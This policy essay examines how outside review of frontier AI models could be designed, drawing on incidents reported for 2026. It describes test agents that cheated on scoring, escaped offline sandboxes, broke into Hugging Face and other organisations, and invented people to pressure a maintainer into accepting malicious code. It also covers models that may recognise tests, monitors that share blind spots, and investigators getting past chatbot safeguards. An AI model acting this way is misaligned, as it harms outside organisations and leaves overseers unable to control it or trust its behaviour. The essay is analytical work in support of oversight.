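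METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, had access to early versions of OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025. METR gave the model software and research tasks, and the model tried to cheat in roughly 1–2% of attempts, for example by tampering with the scoring. OpenAI went ahead with the release. METR warned at the time that testing a model's abilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage the risk. Cheating of this kind by a different model was a main cause of OpenAI's much more serious incident in 2026.

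The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user, and continued testing after the release in July 2025. It found two security flaws that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same system's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute versions of the model that did not refuse requests, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Reviewers and developers work well together on flaws like these because a tester can demonstrate the problem and then check the repair.

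By 2026 some tests could no longer measure the full abilities of the most capable models. Basckeira's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* summarises AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which could attack a simulated company network without human help. In April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert hacking challenges. METR also tested Mythos Preview on long tasks, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the result as "at least" 16 hours of work, the most that METR's existing tasks could measure. METR could therefore give only a lower limit on the model's ability, but a safety case needs an upper limit.

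Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of the model's hacking capabilities. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said it had held the model back for four months. Anthropic made that decision itself, and nothing published shows how much the results of outside reviews influenced it.

METR has since had much wider access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let it review internal data and interview staff about the pace of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR could not have learned this by testing a finished model.

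### Who decided to delay which model

On 24 June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science. Officials would approve customers one at a time during this preview. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

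Anthropic's delays were its own decisions. Amodei described several of them in an essay on 30 November, and they are easy to confuse. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for Anthropic's next model, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats it as a delay to a release, but quotes a passage from Amodei about a separate pause with no fixed length.

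| What the company delayed | Who decided | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | It ended when officials agreed to a wider release |
| General release of new Anthropic models | Anthropic | When its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, are good enough |
| Full use of a new model inside Anthropic | Anthropic | After more testing and better monitoring |
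| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | In January 2027, after at least six weeks, or later if Amodei is not satisfied |

Amodei said no particular incident prompted the six-week delay. He called it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed to the rise.

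No outside reviewer ordered any of these delays. Anthropic has since given staff from METR and two other organisations "employee-like access", so they may be able to judge whether it has met its own conditions by January, but Anthropic will still decide. In September, Amodei had acknowledged a similar limit in the company's long safety reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the remark as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

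### Released chatbots that planned attacks

In spring 2026 GAO, Congress's audit agency, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It asked two of them for help with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for help with attacking the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that all four produced feasible plans with targets, timing and methods, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

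The chatbots refused requests or removed information, and some of the companies' systems suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

The chatbots assembled existing information in hours, a task that GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months. GAO tried only one scenario on each chatbot, so the results cannot show which company's safeguards are best.

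Earlier reviewers had already found this kind of weakness. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, though this was becoming harder. Experts took about 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Companies released their models knowing that a determined user could probably defeat the safeguards, so the GAO result is better seen as a residual risk they had accepted than as something reviewers had missed. No regulator had set a standard for how much of that risk was acceptable.

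The US government reacted much more strongly to another reported bypass. In June, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, two days after someone posted a technique on X for getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic examined the technique and said it revealed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities", according to The Next Web.

### Agents that reached other organisations

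An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment with simulated targets. In 2026, agents under test reached real organisations in several cases.

The worst incident began at OpenAI in May, while the company was training research models for internal use only. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone and offline began leaving one another notes in a shared software store. On 26 May, one of them reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July did not understand its significance. They repaired the system and restarted the hacking tests.

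Within days, agents that could not solve their test problems were looking for the answers in other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July.

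The test gave the agents no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems (22%), and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently, but only after the breach.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

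That search missed some records. Anthropic found them while gathering material for an independent review by METR, before the reviewers had started, and identified a fourth incident. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI then had its own incident. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It left the internet connected and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

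Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 involved such actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs that AISI had set up properly.

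Both developers changed their practices. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also restricted access to the model mainly responsible, tightened its sandboxes and put more computing power into monitoring. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause in testing was a reasonable precaution, but it limited what outsiders could learn about those models' most dangerous skills.

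### Why review just before release can come too late

A review triggered by a planned release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Even for a model that is later released, the review may come after the riskiest period. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so a review of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it. Developers also tend to run hacking tests with fewer safeguards than they apply to the models customers use.

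Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. If so, a review of the public version could have correctly found it safe enough for customers while the same model was breaking into companies from a test environment. Review before release still helps prevent misuse by customers, because they cannot misuse a model until they have it. It does much less to prevent accidents at the developer or a testing partner.

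Monitoring was also too slow. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for three days, since 25 July. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between an agent first reaching the internet and the alert that led the company to find out everything that had happened. An outside reviewer could have asked in May who was responsible for acting on such signs, though it is less certain that anyone at OpenAI would have acted on the question.

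### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A test shows what a model did for a particular tester, with that tester's tools, time and budget, and someone else may be able to get the model to do more. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

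The OpenAI incident shows two ways a test can underestimate a model. Most of the harmful activity came from agents that used an exceptionally large amount of computing to reason about their task, so a test that allowed less computing could have missed it. The agents also shared discoveries between runs that were meant to be separate, and together they achieved far more than a test of any one agent would suggest.

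Evaluators reply that they already try to measure a model at its strongest. They ask for versions without refusals or filters, give the model good tools, and describe results as lower limits, as METR did with Mythos Preview. This makes a dangerous result convincing, but a harmless result is still weaker evidence. The tests that draw out the most ability are also the most likely to cause an incident, as AISI discovered.

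### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. This may change how the model behaves. For example, it may behave well only when it recognises a test.

Suppose reviewers give a model 1,000 chances to sabotage a task and it takes none. Normally they could be 95% confident that it would sabotage fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 of them are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the reviewers have learned nothing about its behaviour in real use. They usually don't know how many tests the model recognises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

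A model that mistakenly believes it is being tested can also behave worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. A newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against concluding much from so few cases. AISI is still unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

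Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying past users' conversations with a new model. These conversations are real, but they mostly show ordinary use and contain few chances to do something catastrophic. Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's investigators learned this way that some agents had considered that their actions were probably unauthorised. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, so it may have recognised a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention one.

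### Deadlines, updates and open models

Reviewers with only a few weeks have to choose a few dangers to test for. The agents at OpenAI left their first note on 12 May and got hold of Hugging Face passwords on 10 July. A 30-day review that started with that first note would have ended a month before the break-in. Anthropic's search shows more directly that quick reviews can miss incidents. The company found its first three within two days of starting but didn't find the fourth until August. To make better use of short reviews, evaluators build their tests in advance and increasingly work inside companies all year. Evaluators who already know the systems can get much more done in a short review, provided the company keeps giving them access.

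Developers also keep changing their models. A fault that a tester finds in an early version may be gone by release, as Anthropic believed of the fault in Opus 4, but further training can also introduce a new one. Even if the model stays the same, giving it internet access or better tools can make it far more dangerous. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for older models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Evaluators can repeat their most important tests after each significant change, which takes less work than a new review, but these tests are more likely to catch a known problem that has returned than a new one.

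The developer of an open model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Those people also have the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so they can remove its safeguards by training it further. A reviewer therefore has to consider what the worst user could eventually turn the model into.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and asked outside experts to comment on the method. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But the conclusion depends on the training methods OpenAI tried, and anyone with a copy of the model can apply methods invented later.

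## How to design a failsafe review for advanced AI

A review tied to a model's release date would have done little to prevent the worst AI incidents of 2026. Several proposals from Washington and London would start reviews earlier and give reviewers more power. Each covers only part of the process, so a government would have to combine them.

### When the review begins

A government could require a review before a company trains a model, before the company's own staff use it, or before the public can.

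| Trigger | What reviewers can examine | What the company can still change | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Plans, security and the environment the model will run in | Almost everything | What the finished model can do |
| Before internal deployment | A working model and the monitoring around it | Access, tools and further training | Accidents during training |
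| Before public release | A nearly final model | The release date, the filters and who gets the model | Months of internal use, and models the company never releases |

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain to license both the development and the deployment of models above set thresholds of computing power. Reviewers can't test a model before it is trained, but they could check the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly offline environment during training, and an outside reviewer could have tested that environment before any model ran in it.

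Reviews before internal deployment have support in both the US and Britain. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports wrote to the US Senate. They said models need more examination before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally, and audits should be mandatory and independent. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment.

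The rule would need a clear definition of internal deployment, because staff often start using a model gradually. One workable definition is that deployment begins when the model first acts on the company's real systems, or when anyone outside the team training it can first give it work.

The main review is probably best held when reviewers have a working model but few people depend on it yet. A short containment check could come before training. The review before release could then focus on the risks that release adds, mainly misuse by customers.

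An approval should not last indefinitely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. It also proposes periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for federal rules also includes continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

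### A common hazard scale

AI companies now set most of their own danger thresholds, so two equally dangerous models can have very different safeguards. The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have government agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. The standards agency NIST would develop it with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

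The proposal is based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Those ratings depend largely on facts a reviewer can look up, such as how much plutonium a building holds or which virus a laboratory stores. An AI model's level would instead depend on tests, which can underestimate it, and a new tool could suddenly move the same model up a level. Regulators should therefore assign a level to a model together with its tools and setting, and should choose the higher level when the tests leave them unsure between two.

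Loss of control is the hardest hazard to rate on a scale because it depends on a model's abilities, what the model tends to do, and how closely people supervise it. A moderately capable model that nobody supervises could be more dangerous than a more capable one under close supervision.

A scale also doesn't set how much risk is acceptable at each level. The Commons committee lists the lack of such limits first among its ten gaps. It thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Scientists can estimate the chance of a disaster but have no special authority to say what chance the public should accept.

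### What an AI safety case has to argue

A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that it would not try. Tests give little support to the last claim, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument from inability for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

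- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to tests.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The argument is valid, so a reviewer has to focus on whether the premises are true and what the argument's terms mean.

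Six outside reviewers examined a DeepMind safety case for about a day a week over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but they found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose a definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths in one incident. California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths, so an accident that killed 60 people could count under the law but not in the review.

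The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

The reviewers objected mainly to the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

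Nobody had to hide anything for the CrowdStrike or Knight Capital incidents to happen. CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample because a scheming model might need to get only one harmful change approved, and could pass it off as a mistake. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind, which may have unpublished hazard analyses.

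*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, finds significant limitations in the safety-case work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It offers them methods from older industries.

Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities also become outdated as models improve. As DeepMind's reviewers note, developers are working to improve many of the abilities these arguments assume are missing, because those abilities make models more useful. By 2026 the strongest models could attack a simulated company network without help, so their developers can no longer argue that the models are bad at hacking and have to show that the safeguards would work.

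That depends on people as well as software. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and a model attempts 200 of them. If nobody responds to the alerts, the chance that at least one action gets through is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the first alert shuts the model down at once, an action gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 1% chance of happening. The weakest part of this kind of safety case is the assumption that the monitor's misses are unrelated, because a model that found a kind of action the monitor misses could use it every time.

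The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the DeepMind safety case. If they had worked full time, they could have finished in about three weeks. That would fit within the 30 days the American order allows, but it would leave little time to test the model itself.

### Who should examine the model

Under the American order, the NSA helps write the classified tests and judges the results. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that no outside expert can then catch the agency's errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. Universities or non-profits usually manage these centres, whose government contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies could not fund them.

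The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes the plan in more detail. A centre would test the model in a secure environment and report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is "undetermined". The NSA's director would still make the decision. The plan would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million in each year after that.

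The "undetermined" option is valuable because reviewers who can only answer yes or no may hide their doubts. These centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the agencies that want to use the models, because the Department of Defense pays for the centres and the NSA is part of that department.

The proposal for a hazard scale would instead place federal examiners inside the companies, who would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during model development. Bank supervisors and the resident inspectors at nuclear plants already work this way. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

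Permanent examiners could notice a problem, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another, months before anyone plans a release. But examiners who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. They may also see signs of a problem without understanding them, as inspectors at the Davis-Besse reactor did with a serious leak.

Brundage and colleagues propose building up a profession of private auditors. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can prove.

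| Level | Length | What auditors can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model and read some internal documents |
| 2, moderate | At least months | Read full safety cases and samples of logs, interview staff, and repeat some of the company's own tests |
| 3, high | Several years | Examine all models in full and look into any area of concern |
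| 4, very high | Continuous | Detect deliberate deception by the company |

In January 2026, they described level 1 as the best current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud.

They also argue that auditors should examine a whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the overall danger. A company may have a well-protected public model and a riskier one that only its staff can use. OpenAI's breach, which happened months after the paper came out, fits that description closely. Some of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from more auditing, but that does not weaken this argument.

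Private auditing could expand faster than a government agency, but auditors have the worst conflict of interest if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also say that new ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently. The Gujarat trial gives good reason to go further and have a regulator assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund.

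A government could use all three kinds of reviewer, with examiners watching daily work, research centres testing for dangerous abilities and private auditors checking the company as a whole. If it can afford only one at first, examiners inside the companies are probably the best choice, because most of the serious incidents so far began out of public view.

### The power to stop a model

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation offers no guarantee when Britain's AI Security Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It therefore includes the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among the ten gaps it identifies.

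The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A British order could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop a company in California from training the model or using it internally.

Proposed US laws could go further. A bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

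A government needs both powers, because a shutdown order cannot reach the downloaded copies of an open model.

The law should also specify what happens if reviewers don't finish in time. For models at the highest hazard levels, the company should have to wait until the review is finished, as a reactor company does. At lower levels, the company could deploy the model without waiting.

Officials could misuse this power to punish a company they disliked. Written reasons, a quick appeal, and a time limit on each order would make that harder. Once an order expired, officials would have to justify a new one.

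### An invented review

The following case is hypothetical, including the company Northgate, its model Heron, and the regulator. The regulator uses a four-level hazard scale and already has examiners at Northgate.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Northgate tells the regulator about a large training run. Examiners find a route from the test environment to the internet, and Northgate closes it. |
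| 5 April | In early tests Heron breaks into a simulated company network. The regulator places it at level 3. |
| 19 April | Northgate submits a safety case for use by 3,000 staff, with internet access. |
| 17 May | The regulator allows 150 staff to use Heron offline and refuses wider use for now. |
| 14 June | After repairs and a new test, the regulator allows all 3,000 staff to use Heron online. |
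| 2 August | Northgate applies to release Heron to the public. |
| 20 August | The regulator approves release for 12 months on Northgate's own computers, but not as an open model. |
| 6 October | Northgate wants to let Heron work unattended for days. The approval does not cover this, so reviewers have to test it first. |

The decision in May depended on two programs that monitored Heron's actions. Each missed about 10% of harmful actions, so Northgate argued that only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, would get past both. The standard for level 3 required 95% confidence that this figure was below 2%.

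Assessors from a research centre staged 400 harmful actions. Each monitor missed about 40, as Northgate had said, but 24 actions, or 6%, got past both. Northgate had built the two monitors from the same AI model, so they shared blind spots. The assessors also learned from night staff that nobody read weekend alerts until Monday.

Northgate replaced one monitor with a program built on another company's model and hired people to cover weekends. In a new test, three of 400 actions got past both monitors, which just met the standard.

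One assessor still objected because, in a fifth of the runs, Heron's written reasoning had mentioned that it might be a test. The regulator published the objection and required Northgate to check a sample of Heron's real work every month.

The review delayed wide internal use by eight weeks and public release by 18 days. If it had begun only when Northgate applied for release, 3,000 staff would have used Heron online for 15 weeks while 6% of harmful actions could get past both monitors. In many real reviews, the delay would be similar but the reviewers would find nothing as clear as a shared blind spot.

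### What experts expect

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce four types of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before deployment would be effective, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

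These percentages show how many experts agreed, not how much they thought the risk would fall. An expert who expected audits to cut a risk by 5% and one who expected 60% could both have agreed that audits would be effective.

The experts also had to assume that the law would require the audits, auditors would do them well and competent regulators would oversee them. The voluntary reviews of 2026 do not meet those conditions. About 80% of the experts worked at universities or non-profits and 8% in industry, so the survey included few of the people who would have to go through the audits.

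A forecaster could estimate the effect by multiplying three factors, as for nuclear reviews: the share of the risk that the review covers, the share of dangerous flaws that reviewers find, and the share of those flaws that companies fix. If half the risk comes from models after their release, and the other two shares are 40% and 75%, a review before release would cut the total risk by 15%. An earlier review that also covered internal use, and so 80% of the risk, would cut it by 24%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that starting earlier could help as much as hiring much better reviewers.

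### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a review is that it delays a model's benefits, which may include faster medical research or help for defenders repairing software. Reviewers who already know a company's systems can work faster, and models at low hazard levels could skip the full review. Some people think delay is desirable for the most dangerous models. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes OpenAI's former safety lead, who wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

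Delay does more harm when there is foreign competition. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes how Chinese open models are putting pressure on American policy. A review of a few weeks would use up only part of a lead of several months, and it would still protect people from accidents at home. But no national review can stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous open model. That would take an agreement between governments. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

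Reviewers may also come to serve the industry. The American order has no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access, and Liu warns that companies could exploit this. Public criteria would help, as would moving examiners between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards. But these rules also shrink the pool of people willing to do the work, so the government would have to pay well.

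Giving more people access to a model creates more ways to steal it, and a thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft. To reduce this risk, reviewers can work on the company's premises, and the company can limit the most sensitive material to a few of them. Reviewers may even improve security, since a good review would test whether an outsider could steal the model.

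A favourable review can make people less careful, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did. Reviewers can limit this by stating which dangers they did not test for, how much access they had and when their finding expires. A company's advertising will probably leave those details out, so the regulator should publish them.

The most fundamental objection is that there is no accepted science of AI risk. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British Parliament, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Singer and colleagues favour laws like California's, which make companies disclose evidence that can guide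 later rules.

Early standards should concentrate on faults that a tester can demonstrate, such as an open internet connection or a monitor that misses 6% of harmful actions. Reviewers can find these faults without a complete theory, but they would need one to say that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, so they should not claim such precision. If a regulator blocks a model because of a danger that experts dispute, it should acknowledge the dispute and set a date to review the decision.

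Critics also disagree about which government should make the rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that differing state rules would be costly and confusing, and wants one federal law that overrides them. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. A single review would save companies from repeating the same tests, but if Congress set a weak standard, states could not strengthen it.

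### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

Neither AI developers nor nuclear forces can safely wait for a catastrophe to reveal what is wrong. Both rely on safeguards that can fail together, and their secrecy hides whether anyone acted on a review. The lessons about independent reviewers, shared blind spots and follow-up should therefore apply to AI.

Nuclear reactors are a closer match for advanced AI than nuclear weapons are. Private companies run reactors, the public benefits from their use, and a regulator can refuse to license them. Governments hope never to use their nuclear weapons, whereas an AI model may do an enormous number of tasks a day, so even a very low failure rate can produce many failures. A model that did 100 million tasks a day and failed at one in a million would fail 100 times a day.

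The comparison fails in two respects, because AI models change more often than missiles and are easier to copy than warheads. A missile may stay in service for decades with few changes, so a review every five years can keep up with it, but a company can change an AI model every week. A stolen or open model can also spread to thousands of computers, so a shutdown switch, unlike a lock on a warhead, protects only the copies that its owner still controls.

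Engineers also understand warheads far better than they understand large AI models. They can trace the electrical path to a warhead's detonators and put a barrier across it, but nobody can yet point to the part of a model that would make it break into another company's servers. Unlike a warhead, an AI model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. AI reviewers therefore have to consider whether the system itself is deceiving them, while nuclear reviewers worry only about deception by people.
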